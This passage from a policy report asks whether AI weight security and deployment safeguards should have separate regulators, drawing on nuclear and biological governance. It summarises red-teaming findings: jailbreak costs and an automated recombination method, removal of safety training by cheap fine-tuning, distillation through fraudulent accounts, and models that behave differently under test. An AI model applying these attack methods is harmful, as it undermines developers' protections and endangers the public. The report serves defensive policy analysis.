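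### How far each arrangement divides the tasks

Of the four degrees of division (objectives, standards, regulators and treaties), present AI practice uses mainly the first two:

| Arrangement | Objectives | Standards | Supervisor | Can one task's requirements rise alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Separate | Separate | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One argument for both | Different measures, no fixed lists | The company, with some outside review | Yes in its own plan, less so in its recommendations |
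| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Separate | Separate | The company | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Shared | Vary by stage | The company | Yes, as the model changes stage |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Separate | Separate | The company | Yes |
| EU Code | Separate | Separate commitments in one chapter | European Commission | Yes |
| SB 53 | Shared | Written by each company | California's attorney general | Only if the company's framework says so |
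| RAND's government option | Shared | One regime | One new institute | Not specified |

None of these arrangements gives the two tasks to separate regulators or rests on separate treaties. This is only weak evidence for a single regulator, because neither the Commission nor California seems to have tried separate ones. The Commission received all its powers over general-purpose models in one law, and California largely adopted a kind of document that companies were already writing.

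The case for separate standards is stronger, because several companies needed them for practical reasons. A model's weights need protection before it has customers, and an ability such as automating research can require stronger security without requiring new limits on users. But Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists, and OpenAI now organises its protections by stage. Both changed partly because they now need to guard against the model itself.

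## Can weight protection be regulated apart from deployed use?

Most of the daily work of protecting model weights could be regulated separately from what customers do with the model, because the threats and tests differ so much that one set of detailed standards would probably serve both areas badly. But stolen weights, distillation and open release affect both areas, so the two sets of rules would need links between them.

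### The case for separate standards

Weight theft and misuse of deployed models involve attackers with very different resources. The strongest thief on RAND's scale is a state operation with up to $1 billion to spend, while someone jailbreaking a model may need less than $100. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, measured the cost of finding universal jailbreaks for four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

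A universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find in cybersecurity, and one that worked in every field tested cost $58. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, so an expert might do better.

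Protecting weights and regulating deployed use also require different skills. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote a program that recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. Experience with such work is little help in designing a secure network, vetting staff or catching a spy.

Outsiders can also test misuse protections much more easily than weight protection. Anybody with an account can try to jailbreak a model, but only people given access by the developer can simulate a theft of its weights. Public rankings may therefore push companies to improve their filters, while customers have no way to compare how well companies guard their weights. The bodies that set up the American security regimes RAND studied did so because they believed the market alone would not produce adequate protection. That reasoning applies more strongly to weights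 than to filters, and would justify giving inspectors more intrusive powers over weights.

Weight protection and safeguards on deployed use probably also change at different speeds. A developer can update a filter for all its customers in a day, and may have to, because a new jailbreak can spread that quickly. A secure data centre takes much longer to design and build. An agency that revised its standards every three years might keep up with changes in data centres but not with new jailbreaks.

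Secrecy is a weaker argument for regulating weight protection separately from deployed use. A developer has to hide its network plans and the gaps in its alarms, but can safely publish more about how well its filters work. The difference is only one of degree, though, since FAR.AI published its results but withheld some of its attacks.

Finally, a developer can be good at preventing misuse of its deployed models but poor at protecting their weights, or the reverse. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch assessed four companies' protections for their mid-2025 models. It found decent evidence that OpenAI's filters against biological misuse were robust, but guessed that the company's security was only slightly above SL2. It found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, but the company had published almost nothing about its filters. These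 judgements are one commentator's and are over a year old, but they show why a law should set a minimum for each task, so that a company cannot offset weak security with good filters.

### Two routes to the same harm

A thief with the weights avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusal training cheaply. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

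The researchers achieved that price without stealing anything, by using an OpenAI service that lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it could count as a breach of weight protection. But the altered copy stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can test and delete it, so deployment rules are better suited to it.

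To keep dangerous help from someone, a developer has to block both jailbreaking and weight theft. Suppose a group of extremists has a 30% chance of getting such help by jailbreaking a model and a 5% chance through stolen weights. If the two chances are independent, the group's overall chance is 33.5% (1 − 0.7 × 0.95). Perfect weight protection would reduce this only to 30%, while filters that cut the chance of a successful jailbreak to 10% would reduce it to 14.5%.

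The priorities reverse if excellent filters cut the chance of a jailbreak to only 1%. The overall chance would then be about 6%, nearly all of it from theft. A regulator that knew only the chance of a jailbreak, or only the chance of theft, could not tell where extra protection would help most.

Estimates of the chance of theft should include copies that attackers obtain second-hand. AI Lab Watch pointed out that even if extremists cannot steal the weights, a more capable group might steal them and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. A foreign intelligence service could help terrorists this way without intending to.

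An AI agent working inside the company could also give an attacker who hijacked it a way into the systems that hold the weights.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Even perfect weight protection would not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes, or less than 2% of a hypothetical one-terabyte file of weights. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to slow the theft of weights could still let all of those answers through, because the service has to send answers to its users.

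In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the prompts, such as a request for a careful data analysis, would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the pattern because similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

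The US government opposes only some kinds of distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but condemned large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of the traffic went through resellers that hid the customers' locations. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

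The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for a later update, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat the list as exact.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It said American companies distil Chinese models too, and accused the United States of double standards and of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

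The comparison with American companies is only partly convincing. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Still, distillation itself is legal, and breaking a company's terms is not the same as breaking the law. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials at talks in July said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, 2026).

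The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent estimates are closer to the second view. In February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Moonshot and MiniMax might together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but the article still did not consider distillation crucial. Epoch AI guessed in April that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not enough to offset having a tenth of a rival's.

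One reason for doubt is that a small model cannot learn everything from a large one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (learned numbers) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Another reason, given by Beren (2026) in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, is that the largest improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other developers' models.

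On this evidence, the agencies seem to have overstated the importance of distillation, although they may hold classified evidence. The estimates by Interconnects and Epoch AI also predate some of the alleged activity, including Moonshot's alleged use of Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Distillation is useful enough to need rules, but it produces an incomplete copy that is less valuable than the weights, so protecting the weights is still worthwhile.

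Preventing distillation is difficult. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering or restricting a model's answers to make them less useful for training another model. Only one worked well, and only in mathematics. Giving the final answer without the worked steps cut the distilled model's score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its coding was unaffected, perhaps partly because the model could already code before the experiment. Replacing 30% of the original model's answers with wrong ones barely affected mathematics or coding.

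The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. That would spare most honest customers, and a developer could alter more than 30% of the answers. But wrongly suspected customers would get bad answers without knowing it. Gomes lists secure hardware as another remedy for distillation, but it hides only the weights, and distillers can work from the answers alone.

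The more promising defences against distillation are account checks and monitoring, which are already part of deployment, so deployment rules should cover distillation explicitly. A regulator that looked only for dangerous questions would miss distillation that uses ordinary ones, such as questions about spreadsheets.

### When a developer publishes the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the need to protect them, since they are no longer secret. The developer still has to protect the file until release, and should help users recognise altered copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that release cannot be reversed, because people who have downloaded the weights can copy them indefinitely.

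Deployment rules would still matter, but they would apply at a different time and partly to different people. The developer can no longer filter or monitor every use. A company that hosts the model for others can add its own filters, but someone who runs it at home doesn't have to. Licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to military use in China even though the licence forbade it. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it.

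Most of the developer's work therefore has to come before release. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of openness, with access depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might first give the weights to selected researchers and publish them only if tests showed that the risks were manageable. But weights given to selected researchers may soon leak to everyone, as LLaMA's did.

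Gomes objects that restricting open models can move the risk elsewhere. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the processors that advanced AI requires, so people in many other countries depend on models they can download and run locally. If they lose access, they may turn to foreign providers or unsupervised informal channels. Gomes supports this with cases of chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it does not show that restrictions increase the total risk.

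Before publishing a model, a developer should find out what people could do with a copy that had no misuse protections. It needs the same information to decide how well to guard a model it keeps secret, because a thief's copy would also lack those protections. One assessment could therefore inform both decisions, even if separate regulators used it.

### Outside testers and secret weights

Suppose a developer suspects that an unreleased model could help people make biological weapons, and asks six outside biologists to test it. The biologists want the filters off, because filters can hide what the model can do. They also want to fine-tune the model to see what a thief could get from it after removing its refusals. And they want to study its internal workings, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warned that this could leave dangerous abilities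 undetected.

The security team opposes all of this because each tester is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and a version without filters would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the finished product. The worry is realistic. In April 2026, unauthorised people reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

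A regulator responsible only for weights would probably side with the security team, and one responsible only for deployed models with the biologists. But the developer has several ways to give the biologists useful access without giving them the file:

| Arrangement | What the testers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A private API with the filters off | Ask dangerous questions directly | They cannot fine-tune the model or look inside it |
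| The developer fine-tunes the model to the testers' instructions | See what a thief could obtain | They have to trust the developer to follow the instructions |
| Screened testers work on the developer's premises | Study the model's internal workings | Few people qualify, and they depend on their host |
| Secure hardware runs only tests that both sides approve | Keep their questions secret too | The hardware may not resist a capable state |

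The private API is a sensible start, and a strict limit on outgoing data need not hinder its use. If the biologists sent 300,000 prompts and received 2,000 tokens in reply to each, the answers would total 2.4 gigabytes. A limit of 5 gigabytes for the whole project would be more than enough for them, but would let a thief take only 0.5% of a one-terabyte file. But those 600 million tokens would be 15% of the amount used to distil DeepSeek-R1, so the developer should also monitor the testers' prompts and forbid them to train other models on the answers.

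If the first results were worrying, the developer could fine-tune the model for the biologists. A few dozen examples might be enough, so this would take little effort. On-site work could be limited to questions that the model's answers cannot settle.

Security staff could also help the testers by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. If the model the developer later releases has the same fingerprint, the regulator knows the biologists tested those same weights, and nobody has to hand over the file. The regulator would still have to check the filters separately, because they are not part of the weights.

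### Links between the two rulebooks

These cases suggest several links that separate rules would need. The details below are inferences, and nobody has tested them as a complete system.

A shared threat assessment is most important. It would describe what a model can do, who might want to misuse or steal it, and how likely each is to succeed by jailbreaking, theft or distillation. Companies already do part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies call for both weight security and deployment measures when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Under a divided system, each regulator could set its own requirements from the same assessment. The regulators would need to update the assessment when another developer published an equally capable model, because stealing the first model would then add less danger.

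Some changes would also need a joint review, including letting customers fine-tune a model, showing them its reasoning, moving the weights to another company's data centre, giving agents new permissions and publishing the weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar approach in which people who assess misuse protections also consider the security of the surrounding infrastructure. Most changes, such as a new lock or a small improvement to a filter, would affect only one task and would not need a joint review. For an urgent fix for a jailbreak, the review could come afterwards.

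Incident reports should reach both regulators too. If somebody steals the weights, the security team may find out first, but the people responsible for deployed models also need to know, because their filters don't restrict the stolen copy. A distillation campaign may be visible only when several companies share data, since each might see just a few hundred of the accounts. The US agencies therefore recommend combining information from developers, cloud platforms and resellers. A short common report could go out immediately, with the technical details of the breach in a restricted annex.

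Somebody must also have the authority to settle disputes. In the case of the six biologists, that person could require the developer to fine-tune the model for them and to keep the altered copy on its own computers.

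## Who argues for and against borrowing from nuclear governance?

Researchers have published dozens of works on what AI policy could learn from nuclear history. Most discuss arms races, the early years of the bomb or an international agency for AI. Few ask whether governments should copy the division between safety, security and safeguards. Critics also mostly object to the idea of an agency, so even a sound objection may not apply to the narrower idea of dividing regulatory tasks.

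### A survey of 43 works

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works, then checked reference lists for more. The review included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or policy. It excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

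The 43 works cover four problem areas: the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it, international security and deterrence, international institutions such as the IAEA, and domestic safety regulation. None of these areas concerns the division between safety, security and safeguards.

Three of the works come fairly close. Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals, and Cha drew lessons from the IAEA's safety rules. Stein and colleagues compared public and private auditors. Under their approach, private firms could audit security with public oversight, while a public body tested the most safety-critical models. Different organisations would then handle weight protection and model testing, though it seems odd to give private firms the task where the main opponents are foreign intelligence services.

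The search may partly explain the gap. Hatz's listed search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but not "nuclear security" or "physical protection". Some relevant papers are missing from the reference list, including one that compares AI directly with the nuclear split between safety and security. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) applies all three nuclear tasks to AI, but only to AI tools that nuclear plants use.

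Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. One comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Another comes from Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord inferred that the key ideas behind advanced AI would probably leak even from a laboratory with comparable security.

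This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but almost any history can supply warnings. Hatz's selection rules also favoured people who already thought the comparison worth pursuing. A legislator who wants to copy the nuclear division needs more than a useful vocabulary, because the tasks in AI security must resemble the nuclear ones in the respects that matter.

Borrowing nuclear terms can also mislead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a proposal from November, praises the IAEA's "rigorous inspections" as part of international nuclear safety and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their source. But those inspections belong to IAEA safeguards, and the nuclear safety conventions do not provide for any. Anyone who followed this model to prevent AI accidents would be copying an inspection power from safeguards.

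### Where supporters draw the line

In *Safety is not Enough* (2025), Irma Argüello, who chairs a security foundation in Buenos Aires, argues for dividing AI risks into unintended failures, which belong to safety, and deliberate misuse, which belongs to security. The paper compares model weights to the fissile core of a bomb and proposes a "security layer" for AI. This would include licences for advanced models, ways to trace their users, detection of harmful fine-tuning, and accountability for anyone who publishes weights that nobody can then track.

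Argüello's argument supports dividing AI regulation, but along a different line. Argüello puts both a spy who steals model weights and a customer who asks for help with a weapon under security, because both act deliberately. A law based on this division would have one set of rules for theft and misuse and another for accidents.

The argument for separating the two kinds of risk is that mixing them produces the wrong remedies. For example, testing a model for unexpected behaviour does nothing to stop a state from misusing it. But one law could require remedies for both in separate chapters. Argüello does not settle who should write or enforce the rules, or whether theft and misuse require the same specialists.

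Some of Argüello's nuclear history is also doubtful. Argüello says that safety and security are entangled in AI but kept apart in nuclear governance. The locked escape routes and the B.5.b measures show that they are entangled in nuclear plants too. Argüello also claims that no binding international convention on nuclear security exists, although the amended physical protection convention has 138 parties, according to one of the paper's own footnotes. Argüello may mean a more comprehensive agreement.

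Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, offer better evidence that rules should name each task. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. The case shows that a general duty to manage risk can leave security out. Qi and colleagues also counted words in the technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, which is a crude measure. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI.

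They also argue from diplomacy. When American officials considered helping other countries protect their nuclear systems, they often found safety technology easier to share than security technology, because explaining a security measure could expose weaknesses in American systems. Governments might likewise agree to exchange methods of preventing misuse while refusing to discuss how they guard model weights. They would first have to define their terms, since some languages, including Chinese and Russian, use one word for both safety and security.

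Qi and colleagues don't separate weights from use either. They define security as protecting a system from attackers, and safety as preventing the system from harming the world. On this definition, a jailbreak is a security failure even if the answer it produces is useless, because the attacker has broken a protection. Stealing the weights is a security failure too. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) comes a little closer to separating weights from use. It suggests that safety rules could emphasise testing before release, while security rules set standards for cybersecurity and incident response, but it acknowledges that misuse is hard to assign to either.

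The closest match is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Its main idea is that rival powers will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A separate chapter on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states divides the work into three tasks. "Compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are, "information security" means protecting weights and research ideas, and "AI security" means preventing malicious use and loss of control.

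Each task has its own precedents in weapons control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, which governments track and restrict. They compare weights and research ideas to secret weapon designs, which only screened people may see. For misuse, they point to companies that make DNA to order and refuse to supply known pathogens. Argüello instead compares weights to fissile material. If chips are the better counterpart to fissile material, a law that covered only weights and customers would omit the equivalent of what nuclear governments control most tightly.

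Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend different legal tools for protecting weights and preventing misuse. To protect weights, governments would require simulated attacks on developers' networks, allow stricter background checks and share intelligence about threats. To prevent misuse, governments would test models' protections themselves, since much knowledge about weapons is classified. They would also presume developers partly responsible if somebody used a model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this liability to licensing because the best protections can change every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

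This is a practical reason for separate rules, although a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe even if it is liable. Nuclear liability law often deals with that problem through compulsory insurance or a government guarantee, according to a work in Hatz's review.

In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues aim to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not from the most capable states. They think that stopping every kind of state espionage could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They also consider public release more dangerous than theft by a rival power, because it would give terrorists access. But AI Lab Watch pointed out that terrorists could still obtain a copy stolen by a state.

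The precedents show that people have handled each task before, but not whether securing model weights and preventing misuse need separate regulators, or who would decide when measures for one task obstruct the other. Hendrycks and colleagues present the tasks mainly as layers of defence and leave those questions open.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency check national regulation and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this might work better than controls on nuclear goods, because each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites meant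 that progress no longer depended heavily on computing power.

Belfield would have regulators in each country review risks before training, raise security standards, audit large data centres and decide whether a company may release a risky model. Protecting model weights and deciding on release are separate steps in one regime, mainly because they happen at different times.

| Proposal | Theft of weights | Abuse by users | Unintended failures |
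|---|---|---|---|
| Argüello | Security | Security | Safety |
| Qi and colleagues | Security | Security, with safety covering the resulting harm | Safety |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Information security | AI security | AI security |
| Belfield | Security standards | Approval for release | Risk review and approval for release |

Only the last two proposals separate protecting model weights from controlling how models are used, and neither bases that choice on the nuclear distinction between safety and security. Applied literally, that distinction would probably put people who steal weights and people who jailbreak models in the same category.

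### No plutonium and no clear border

Critics of nuclear-style control often begin by arguing that AI doesn't depend on a special material. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces. Because AI is mostly software, they conclude that IAEA verification methods would not work for it.

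Supporters reply that inspectors could count chips instead. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are a poor substitute. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually make comparable ones. More efficient methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. This is a serious objection to a world agency that depends on controlling chips, and Belfield concedes part of it.

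The objection that AI has no scarce, radioactive material to control is much weaker against weight protection. A developer doesn't need its weights to be radioactive, or AI as a whole to be scarce, to protect one valuable file from thieves. Deployment rules don't depend on a scarce material either, since the regulator can test the service that customers use.

One version of the objection does apply to domestic law. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that nuclear inspectors can measure physical quantities, while a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Both sets of domestic rules would rely on such tests to decide which models need strong protection. If the tests missed an ability, the weights would be poorly guarded and the filters too weak, even if the two sets of rules were separate.

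AI spreads easily, which is a better argument against relying heavily on weight protection. In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe that anyone can download many models that are only one generation behind the best. They also stress how many organisations are involved. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. AI Frontiers adds that controls on a widely useful technology delay its spread but don't stop it.

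Weight protection also delays others' access to a secret model's capabilities. Suppose open-weight models catch up with the secret model after nine months. A theft in the first month gives the thief eight months' advantage, while a theft in the eighth gives only one. The EU's Code of Practice already allows for this. Misuse protections on the secret model would lose some value too, because a customer it refused could use the open one. If the objection is right, both sets of rules are useful for only a limited time, but preventing theft and preventing misuse are still different tasks.

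Klyman and Piliero's strongest point is that AI lacks the fairly sharp line between civil and military use that nuclear technology has. They argue that a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. An AI system that helps scientists design a drug, however, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

They overstate how clear the line is between peaceful and military nuclear work. They describe separating plutonium as a step with no peaceful purpose, but the MOX plant turns separated plutonium into fuel for power stations. The contrast with AI still holds in a weaker form, since a model can switch from a harmless task to a dangerous one with the next question.

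That helps the case for separate rules. A thief gets the same file whatever they intend to do with it, so the people guarding it don't need to know whether a user's question is about medicine or poison. Deployment rules have to account for purpose by looking at who the customers are, what they ask and how they explain it. An international agency that tried to sort peaceful models from military ones would face a much harder problem than either regulator.

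AI Frontiers adds that even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A law on AI therefore has no obvious threshold like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. This is inconvenient for either set of rules, but it is not a reason to combine them.

Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of real harm from advanced models, though not of a threat to humanity's survival. The degree of danger mainly affects how strict and costly the rules should be. A country that expected only moderate harm might choose modest security for model weights and still want separate standards for misuse.

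The critics mostly prefer civilian regulators as models. Afina and Lewis suggest something like the FDA to oversee the release of AI products, with audits and a gradual launch. They also want an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. AI Frontiers recommends existing standards bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. An FDA for AI would work well for deployment rules but would help less against spies.

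Aviation also separates accidents from attacks. Qi and colleagues note that it has one set of measures for the condition and operation of aircraft, and another for screening passengers and strengthening cockpit doors. Someone who rejects every nuclear comparison could still cite aviation as a precedent for this separation.

### Unequal power

Another objection is that the nuclear system is unequal, and would be even if verification worked perfectly. In a study published in April 2026, Rost rated the IAEA system and five AI governance arrangements on six tests from political theory. Rost rated the IAEA system "strained" on "non-domination", the test of whether the people affected by decisions can effectively challenge them. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have nuclear weapons that most other countries have promised not to acquire, and each can veto sanctions.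 *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that these countries can shield their allies as well as themselves.

Argüello rejects copying IAEA safeguards partly because they favour some powers over others. Belfield's agreement on chips could create a similar hierarchy, since countries that already controlled the supply would have great influence over which others could buy. Gomes describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. An AI treaty that mainly restricted poorer countries would be hard to justify without a comparable offer.

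The objection is strong against an international agency with unequal members but weak against domestic rules, because no foreign government can veto a fine that California imposes on a developer. Protecting model weights can still reinforce inequality, because it helps the companies with the best models keep them to themselves. Separate rules might reduce the conflict, since a country that relies on open-weight models could accept common standards for preventing misuse without agreeing to restrict the publication of weights.

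Rost's study also gives some support to division. It gives the IAEA system its top rating for how it allocates authority, with international inspectors verifying promises while national bodies regulate plants and protect material. None of the other five arrangements allocates authority as clearly. The ratings are one person's judgements, which Rost presents as hypotheses for others to test. They also concern the division between international and national authorities, so they offer little evidence on whether one country should have separate rules for weights and use.

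### What biology does better

Biology has a comparable division between biosafety, which aims to prevent accidental infections and releases of pathogens, and biosecurity, which aims to stop people from stealing or misusing them. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, with stricter procedures for more dangerous pathogens.

Model weights are more like a virus than like plutonium, because a thief can copy both weights and viruses. A technician who takes a drop of culture can grow more elsewhere, and the laboratory's inventory may show nothing missing. Written instructions are even easier to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that once somebody publishes a guide to making a biological weapon, others can use it indefinitely.

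Biology also offers a better precedent than anything inside a nuclear plant for separating the security of model weights from the security of model use. Companies that make DNA to order want many customers, most of whom are harmless, and some screen both the buyer and the order. AI developers do much the same with account checks and filters when they deploy a model. A laboratory that stores a virus needs different protections from a company that makes DNA, even though both are trying to keep the same pathogen from the same terrorist.

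Recent work suggests that two sets of rules may not be enough. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the danger depends on a user's expertise, intent and access to laboratory materials as well as on the AI. They would spread responsibilities across everyone involved in biological AI, in proportion to what the systems can do. A DNA supplier might then stop an attack even after a model had given dangerous advice.

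Klyman and Piliero also look to biology, suggesting that developers assess risky models in secure facilities before release, much as scientists study lethal pathogens. But they acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to carry out inspections or enforce its rules, which is a large gap for anyone who wants governments to verify one another's promises about AI.

The nuclear case is more useful there, and also for planning against a determined thief. A design basis threat describes the attacker, whereas biosafety levels depend on the pathogen. Nuclear planners can also test whether guards would arrive in time. A law on protecting model weights could borrow those methods from nuclear security and its customer checks from companies that sell DNA.
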